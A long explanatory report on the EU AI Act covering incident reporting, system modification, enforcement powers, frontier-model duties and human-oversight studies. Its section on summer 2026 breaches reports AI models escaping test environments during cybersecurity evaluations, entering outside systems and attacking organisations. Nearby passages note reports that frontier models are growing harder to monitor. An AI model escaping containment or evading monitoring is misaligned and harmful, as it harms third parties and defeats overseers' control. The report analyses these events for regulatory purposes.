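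That conclusion does not fit the wording of Article 73(9), which covers systems from *providers* that are subject to such laws. A grid operator that builds its own software is both the provider and subject to NIS2, so the limit applies to it. In this example, NIS2 binds the grid operator, but the provider is a software company that may have no duties under either law. Elsewhere, the draft treats an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act, which would be pointless if nobody had to report it as one.

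The Commission has a good practical reason for its reading, because engineers trying to restore power should not have to write two reports. But a NIS2 report goes to a cybersecurity authority, which may not ask whether AI was involved, and the company's other customers use the same software. Until the final guidance settles the point, the company would be wise to report under the AI Act too.

| Event | Article 73, if the company has no equivalent duties | The Commission's draft |
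|---|---|---|
| Burnt-out transformer | The company reports within 2 days | The grid operator reports under NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive only |
| Death | The company reports within 10 days | No report under Article 73 |
| Unfair choice of districts | The company reports within 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | The same |

### A death

In March 2029 a storm brings down a power line. The software classifies the signal as harmless and leaves the line live. Eleven minutes later a farmer touches the line and dies.

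For a death, Article 73(4) requires a report as soon as the provider or deployer suspects a causal link to the AI system, and no later than ten days after learning of the death. But under the Commission's reading for electricity, the company would not have to report the death under Article 73. NIS2 might not require a report either, because it concerns events that compromise data or network services, and the electricity supply may have continued uninterrupted. The final guidance should at least correct this.

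Under the draft's causation test, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. The link may be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. In the farmer's case, the logs show when the line fell and how the software scored the signal. A correct classification would have cut the power within seconds, long before the farmer arrived, so the link is clear.

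The company could not excuse the missed fallen line by citing the 96% detection rate in its technical file, because the draft lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents. The draft excludes incidents caused by users' wrong and unexpected use, but the company would struggle to blame the control room for not answering another device's alarm, because a missed alarm during a storm is easy to foresee.

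The company must also find out why the software failed. It can run the recorded signal through earlier versions. If the version from last autumn detects the fallen line, a later update probably caused the error.

Under Article 73(6), the company must tell the authorities before it makes any correction to the software that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not need their permission, so it can send a message, save a copy of the faulty version with its logs, and install the correction the same day. The authority has seven days from receiving the incident report to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission.

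### An unfair choice of districts

In October 2029 the company compares hours without power across districts. Over the past year, households in the poorest fifth of districts had no power for nine hours on average, compared with three in the richest fifth. The software was designed to minimise economic losses, and it estimated these from electricity consumption, which is higher in rich districts.

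The European Commission's own example of a reportable incident is almost the same case, a system that cuts power to low-income areas because it relies on a proxy for household income. Article 3(49) covers any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, serious or not. The Commission reads this narrowly and wants reports only on infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. A year of unequal power cuts across a region probably qualifies.

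To meet the 15-day deadline, the company will need engineers to measure the gap between districts and a lawyer to decide whether it infringes fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include social origin and property, but the company could argue that protecting the most valuable consumption is a legitimate aim.

The deadline also depends on when the company becomes aware of the incident. The company's plan set a threshold of 1.5 times, and the actual ratio was three, so a quarterly check would probably have found the problem months earlier. Article 73 does not penalise a company for checking late, although an authority could argue that a yearly check breaches Article 72.

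If the company sold the same software in several countries and it caused the same harm there, the incident could be a "widespread infringement", which has a two-day reporting deadline.

### A planned update and an unplanned one

Under Article 3(23), an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose is a substantial modification. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer will use the modified system (Springlex, 2024).

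The company's technical file provides for engineers to retrain the software every three months on new sensor readings of the same kind. The file specifies the data, the tests and the results a new version must achieve. An update that stays within this plan is not a substantial modification. *Recital 128* makes the same exception for planned changes in systems that keep learning while in use.

After the farmer's death, the company wants to add drone pictures and a second model that detects fallen lines in them. The file does not mention these additions, and they affect at least accuracy and cybersecurity, so the company needs a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance and does not exempt improvements, so the company needs the assessment even though the update would make the software safer.

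The assessment could delay a correction that saves lives, even though Article 20 requires the company to correct a non-compliant system immediately. The company can keep the delay short because it does the assessment itself. In the meantime, it can tell the grid operator to send someone to check every suspicious signal. It could also ask the authority to allow early use under Article 46 to protect life.

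The rule gives providers a reason to plan broadly. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who has to repeat the work later. If the company wrote only that it "may retrain the model on any suitable data" in its file, almost any change would count as planned. An authority should reject such a plan, because nobody can assess a change in advance without knowing which data and tests it will involve.

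A deployer can also change how a system behaves without editing its code. Schnurr describes a personnel department that lowers the cut-off for its shortlist in the settings menu. The grid operator could raise the score at which the software switches off a line. It would then switch off fewer lines but miss more damage. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends mainly on whether the company tested the software across the whole range of settings. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

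### When a changed system is still the same system

Suppose the company's plan allows the system's detection rate for fallen lines to drop by up to half a percentage point with each update. After eight updates in two years, the rate could fall from 96% to 92%, which would double the number of missed lines, even though every update stayed within the plan. The company can prevent this by comparing each version with the one it originally assessed, but Article 3(23) does not expressly require that.

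*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats this as a version of the old philosophical puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after its owners have replaced every plank. In the paper's example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients. During an epidemic, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes how the system explains its results, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many of the doctors disagree.

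Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if its function, the requirements that define proper functioning (such as accuracy and fairness), and the level at which it meets them do not change. By this test, the hospital's system has probably become a new one because the fairness rules changed the requirements, unless the provider had planned for such changes. The test is useful because it focuses on what the system is supposed to achieve rather than on its code. Taken strictly, though, it would make every retrained model a new system, since the level always changes a little. The company still has to decide how much change to allow, which it does in its technical file.

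The same problem arises between copies. If three grid operators use the software and each copy retrains on local data, the copies will differ after two years. When the farmer dies in one region, the company has to decide whether the other two copies are also faulty. Ferrario argues that the Act contains no test for this for stand-alone systems. In practice, the company can check by running the recorded signal from the accident through all three copies.

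### What an authority can demand

After the death, the authority can ask the company for the whole technical file. Article 21 requires the company to provide all the information and documents needed to show that the software complies, along with the logs it controls. Article 74 gives the authority full access to the training, validation and test data it needs, remotely if appropriate. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, the authority can also inspect premises unannounced.

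The authority can get the source code only by making a reasoned request. It must need the code to assess whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. These limits protect trade secrets and, for much of the software, barely hinder the authority. A trained model recognises fallen lines, so testing it on recorded storms reveals more than reading its code would. The code could be more useful for checking the formula that engineers wrote to rank districts, since it might show within minutes why poor districts lose power more often.

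### Correction, withdrawal and fines

Even without an order, Article 20 requires the company to correct, withdraw, disable or recall its software immediately if it has reason to think that the software does not comply. The company must also inform the grid operator. If the software poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must also investigate the causes and inform the authority.

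If the authority finds that software posing such a risk does not comply, it can order a correction, a withdrawal or a recall under Article 79. It sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the software in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take appropriate measures too.

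Withdrawing a safety component also removes the protection it provides, so even more fallen lines might stay live without the software. A sensible authority would probably let the grid operator keep using the part that detects damage, with extra checks by staff, but would suspend the part that ranks districts until the company has rewritten the formula.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. The company in this example is a small mid-cap with 500 employees and a worldwide turnover of €120 million.

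| Breach | Maximum for a large company | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million |
| Duties listed in Article 99(4), including a provider's duties under Article 16 | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | €3.6 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | €1.2 million |

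For the last two rows, the lower of the two amounts is now the limit for small mid-caps, as it already was for smaller firms. The European Union's amending law made this change, which reduced this company's maximum fine for breaching its main duties from €15 million to €3.6 million.

Neither Article 99(4) nor Article 16 lists the duties to monitor a system and report serious incidents. If the company concealed the farmer's death and its quality management system lacked proper reporting procedures, the authority could fine it under Article 99(4) for lacking them. If the procedures existed but the managers ignored them, the fine would depend mostly on national law. This is a strange gap, because the authority relies on these reports to learn of most incidents.

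### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

An equality body that hears about the power cuts can use Article 77 to obtain documents about the software if it needs them for its work. Under the original Act, it could ask the company directly. Since the Omnibus, it has to ask the market surveillance authority, which must provide them without undue delay and get them from the company or the grid operator if necessary. If the documents do not show whether the software discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test. For example, the authority could simulate a year of shortages and count the hours without power in each district.

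When an equality body requests the file through the authority, the company doesn't have to answer several bodies, and the authority may already have the file. But Article 77 sets no deadline in days, so an understaffed authority can delay the equality body's investigation. A recital preserves any right that these bodies have under other laws to ask companies directly, so how much they have lost depends on national law.

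### Enforcement so far

No authority can enforce the high-risk rules before December 2027. The first known use of the Act's powers concerns general-purpose models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety incidents. Euronews had described the matter in October as a first test of enforcement (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

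Delays in setting up national authorities helped to postpone the high-risk rules. These authorities still have more to do, but they have started to cooperate. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, notes that the AI Board's agenda for 17 September included enforcement priorities and market surveillance. Uuk reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance and the prohibited practices at the Board's next meeting, on 18 November.

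Such exchanges are useful and inexpensive, but they do not provide staff. To investigate the farmer's death, an authority would need people who understand both machine learning and electricity networks, whom grid operators and software companies also want to hire. When the company's report arrives in March 2029, the authority will have had little more than a year of practice with high-risk systems.

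## A frontier AI model: evaluation and documentation by its developer

The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so the AI Office already has companies to question. National authorities have not yet had a high-risk case.

A conformity assessment depends on the system's intended purpose. The ranking tool's provider could test it on job applications because the provider knew employers would use the tool for them. A large language model has no specific intended purpose, since one customer may build a recruitment tool on it, another a tutor, and a third an agent that operates other software. If only these customers had duties, each would have to examine the same model without being able to see its training data or retrain it. The developer can do both, so the Act gives it separate duties. These do not include a conformity assessment, so no notified body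 examines the model before release and it carries no CE marking.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether through online access, as a download or inside an application. In-house use can also count if the developer needs the model to provide a service to others, or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that adjusts someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the adjustment takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. The ranking company could adapt its supplier's model to job applications with far less computation than that.

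### What every developer must document

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties. The developer must keep a technical file for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The copyright policy must cover publishers that have reserved their rights. For example, if a newspaper's website carries a machine-readable notice against data mining, the developer needs a way to detect and respect it.

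Annex XI lists the contents of the file and is reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XI* and the European Union's *Annex XI* (2024). The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what other companies receive.

| Information | Authorities, on request | Companies that build on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, acceptable uses, licence, release date | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No duty |
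| Training data | Origin, selection and checks for bias | Type, origin and curation | A summary on the AI Office's template |
| Computation and energy used for training | Yes | Not listed | No duty |
| Results of evaluations | Yes | Not listed | No duty |

The ranking company would like to know whether its supplier has tested the model for bias against women, so the missing evaluation results matter to it. But Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53(1)(b) also requires the information to give customers a good understanding of the model's limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. The company can argue that it needs the supplier's bias results to assess its own tool. The supplier can answer that these results are trade secrets, which the same provision protects.

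Developers of free and open-source models do not have to compile the file or inform other companies, provided they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

### The threshold for systemic risk

A systemic risk comes from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, covers significant effects on the EU market and on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its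 training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

A common way to estimate this number is to multiply six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the threshold. With 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the result is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it.

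The Act expects a developer to do this calculation before training starts. Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not amount to a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

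### Whether training compute still tracks capability

The threshold works only if more computation means a more capable model, and better methods have weakened that link. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train with about 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> two years later, a thirty-sixth as many. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

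Models trained with a little under 10<sup>26</sup> operations are still well above the EU's threshold, so the threshold probably still covers the leading developers. It is much less reliable for smaller developers that copy the leaders' methods a year or two later, because their models can be as capable as one that the Act covered in 2025 and still fall below the threshold.

The Commission can respond by designating a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include its capabilities, number of users and access to tools. It can also change the threshold or add others, and Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Replacing computation entirely with a capability test would be a mistake, because a model cannot be tested before it exists. Computation is an easy first filter to apply, and it works before the model is trained. The Commission could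 keep it and add a short set of standard tests for models somewhat below the threshold.

### The Safety and Security chapter

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

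These duties take up less than a page. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets them out in more detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments for models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs this chapter first writes a framework for managing systemic risks across its models. The framework defines risk tiers by what a model can do and sets out the safeguards each tier requires. The developer must also estimate when it will reach the next tier. It gives the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and reviews the framework at least once a year.

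For each model, the developer then examines at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model, works out how harm could occur, estimates how likely and severe that harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model.

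Test results can depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 25 of 50 simulated break-ins. With a simple instruction, the model completes 12. When the testers give it software tools and ten attempts at each task, it completes 31. Based on the first result, the developer could release the model with ordinary safeguards, although a determined criminal would work more like the testers did in the second test. Under the Code, developers should therefore match the skill and resources of realistic attackers when they test a model.

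The developer records the results in a model report, along with its reasons for releasing the model. It must give the AI Office the report by the time of release, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the developer generally updates the report at least every six months. Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation methods and results. The Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) leaves this description to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter.

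The Code also requires the developer to have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but the developer sets the terms of the work. Low pay or a very short testing period could deter evaluators and so allow the developer to use the exception.

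Someone inside the company must be responsible for this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. For example, a research director might own the risk of cyberattacks, a risk officer might monitor it, internal auditors might check their work, and a board committee might oversee them all. The publication focuses on how developers should define and assign these roles, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist.

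The deadlines for reporting incidents resemble those for high-risk systems (two, ten or 15 days, depending on the harm), but the Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters. After the initial report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Who signed, and what signing is worth

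The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), only a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties it covers. Signing the Code does not create one, but until a standard exists, developers may "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance. Article 55 requires developers that follow neither a code nor a standard to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

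Without a presumption, a signatory can only argue that following the Code shows compliance, and the AI Office can reject that argument. In practice the difference may be small, because the Commission assessed the Code as adequate and would find it awkward to punish a developer for following it faithfully. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A dispute is more likely over whether a signatory has done what the Code requires, since phrases such as "state of the art" leave a lot of room for interpretation.

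### One published framework compared with the Code

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, three months before the final text of the Code, so comparing the two shows how much OpenAI had to add when it signed.

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Two capability thresholds for biological and chemical; radiological and nuclear are only research topics |
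| Cyberattacks | Required | Two capability thresholds |
| Loss of control | Required | Thresholds for AI that improves itself; evading safeguards and self-replication are research topics |
| Harmful manipulation | Required | No thresholds; OpenAI relies on other policies |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and outside testing is feasible |

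The framework matches the Code most closely on cyberattacks and least closely on manipulation. OpenAI could close the gaps in a separate document for the AI Office without changing its public framework, but then outsiders would not see the improvement. The Code requires developers to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

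One clause is harder to reconcile with the Code. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promises to do this only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce the change publicly. Under that condition, OpenAI would compare the overall risk with and without its release. Under the Code, a developer judges whether the risks from its own model are acceptable, and a competitor's weaker safeguards do not make those risks acceptable.

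### The summer breaches and the Commission's questions

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

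The Commission used its new powers for the first time in August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name them publicly. In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

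By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk lists the questions:

- how many incidents there had been, and where they affected the EU;
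- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The second question is the most useful, because answering it requires evidence that the framework changed after it failed. An answer could include the old and new rules for test environments and the result of repeating the test that went wrong. The third question matters beyond the incidents, because if developers can no longer see what a model is doing, the evaluations in their model reports become less reliable too.

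On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include breaching the Act's main duties, supplying misleading information, and refusing the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

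### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, and both breaches happened during tests. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

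The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's guidelines treat the main training run as the start of a model's life, and the duty to notify can also arise before release. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

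The Commission's case is strongest if the model was already on the market when the test went wrong, because the exemption in Article 2(8) then no longer applies. If the model was unreleased, the definition gives its developers a serious defence, and only the Court of Justice could settle the matter. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and testing a model's hacking skills is one of the most dangerous things a developer does with it. If unreleased models were exempt, the law would oddly require this testing without requiring developers to do it in a safe environment.

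### Checking what developers report

In an open letter to the EU's leaders, which Uuk also summarises, three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and evaluation results, and to follow up the requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

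Declared computation is easier to verify than evaluation results. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold, but its records show that it ran 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the total would be about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The developer might have a good explanation, such as failed runs or other projects, but the AI Office would know to ask about the difference. To verify evaluation results, it would have to repeat the tests. Article 92 allows the Commission to do this, with or without outside experts, when the information it has received is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks.

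Both companies have given outside evaluators access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that some regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

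OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements improve on testing a finished model from outside for a few weeks, because an evaluator who works alongside the staff can see which tests the company left out of its report. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence, since a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank cannot send the examiner away. Redactions would matter less if the AI Office received the full text. A developer could agree to this in its contracts with evaluators, and the Commission could ask for the unredacted reports when it requests information.

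### Systems built on a developer's own model

Under Article 75, the AI Office supervises a product built on a model if the model's developer, or another company in the same group, sells that product. One authority can then trace a fault from the product back to the model. Exceptions include products under Annex I, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide themselves. If a small company builds a ranking tool on a model bought from another developer, a national authority supervises the tool.

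A national authority that suspects that such a tool does not comply with the rules can ask the AI Office to act, giving its reasons. The AI Office must reply within four months. The developer also reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the member state where the developer or its legal representative is based.

Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority. The Office can ask for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or by a binding decision. It can order a company to explain its system and preserve data, appoint outside auditors, and recover its costs if it finds a breach. Its inspectors can enter premises and seal records only in the EU, so these powers are of limited use against a developer whose engineers and servers are in California. Access to the system and orders to preserve data will probably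 matter more in such cases.

If the AI Office opens an investigation, the company can offer commitments. Under Article 75b, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks them. Otherwise, Article 75c requires the AI Office to send the company its preliminary findings before it decides on a breach. The AI Office can then order changes, impose fines, and enforce its orders with periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion would pay at most about €1.4 million a day. Article 75d gives the company access to the file, apart from confidential and internal documents, and requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on commitments and breaches.

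The publication rule could help smaller providers, who would learn how the AI Office judges a risk assessment or a choice of metric. How soon they learn this depends on the Office's staff. Article 64 now requires "adequate resources" for the Office, but this is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so the amended Act does not guarantee any particular number of engineers.

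## Human overseers: tests of whether people catch a system's errors

Several of the systems described so far rely on a person to catch their mistakes. A radiologist can reject a false mark on a scan, and stadium staff check a face match before they stop anyone. Article 14, which the Omnibus left unchanged, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

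Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so its wording mainly concerns whether a person took part. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 sets a higher standard, because a person who rubber-stamps a system's output provides no meaningful oversight. It is hard to define how effective the oversight must be.

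### The five abilities

Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applications and recommends granting or refusing each one. A loan officer makes the final decision. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the officer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- **Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it.** The officer should know, for example, that the provider tested it on few self-employed people, and should notice if it suddenly refuses nearly all of them.
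- **Remain aware of automation bias,** the tendency to rely too much on automatic output. The article singles out systems that give people recommendations, as this one does.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 70 could mean a 70% chance of repayment or a better score than 70% of applicants. An officer who confuses the two will misjudge many cases.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all.** If accepting a refusal takes one click and reversing it takes a two-page form, the officer has this power on paper but will seldom use it.
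- **Intervene in the system's operation or stop it,** so that it comes to a halt in a safe state. For the bank, that probably means a queue of applications for staff to process by hand. Whether an autonomous system obeys such a command needs technical tests of its own.

The second ability is only awareness of automation bias, and an officer can be aware of it and still accept every wrong refusal. But the first paragraph of Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a warning in the training course should not be enough.

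### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the bank

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the loan system, it could build in a display of the reasons for each score and a simple way to reverse a refusal. It could also have the bank limit the number of applications per officer and arrange second opinions. The provider must identify all these measures before release, and they must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

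A clear display from the provider helps little if the bank gives an officer 200 applications to review in a day. The bank chooses the overseers under Article 26, but the provider writes its technical file before it knows who they are. A test on the provider's own employees, who know the system well and have plenty of time, would therefore overstate how well oversight works at the bank.

### Two people for a face match

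Article 14(5) also bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, these people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Automatic log entries can be enough to record the separate checks.

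The stadium software produced about 30 false alerts per game. If one member of staff wrongly confirms 10% of them, the stadium stops three innocent visitors per game. If a second person also checks the alerts and errs independently at the same rate, the expected number falls to 0.3, or about one visitor every three games. The reduction will be much smaller if the same lookalikes fool both people, or if the second can see the first one's answer. Nobody can tell from a log with two confirmations whether the second person looked properly.

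The rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can have worse consequences in these authorities' work than at a stadium, so the exception removes the second check where it may be most valuable.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested oversight on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report the results in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

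The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and also played a game in which they received a loan, invested it at a profit and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one that did not. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from one of the AIs or with none, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. The researchers told those who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

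Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Their distrust cost them money, since bankers with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid 110 points on average, while the applicants it recommended repaid 120. Without AI, the professionals did no better than random choice.

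The generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, still shifted choices against Italians. Its effect on women is less clear. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that a preference for women turned into discrimination against them, but the full report's results chapter describes a weaker preference for women overall and a bias against them among male professionals.

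Advice that people mostly ignored could still change the outcome, because a small influence adds up over many decisions. Suppose an AI always recommends the German applicant over an Italian one, and professionals with no preference of their own follow it 55% of the time. Out of 100 jobs, Germans would get 55 and Italians 45.

The fair AI removed the gender bias, but German professionals remained biased against Italians. In interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

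The experiment involved no real jobs or loans, and the professionals earned only about €4 to €6 on average. Adding up numbers is also a poor proxy for a career, and the professionals received no feedback on whether they had chosen well, which a good employer could provide. The study is strong evidence that a human decision-maker does not reliably filter out an AI's bias, but it does not measure how often people notice a particular error, which would require researchers to know which outputs are wrong.

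### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, the doctors each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

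Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, but the flawed advice had planted errors in only three. If those errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

The trial was small and used written cases rather than patients. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. All the doctors had access to AI, so the trial does not show whether they would have done better without it. Still, the wrong recommendations misled doctors who had more training than many banks will give their loan officers.

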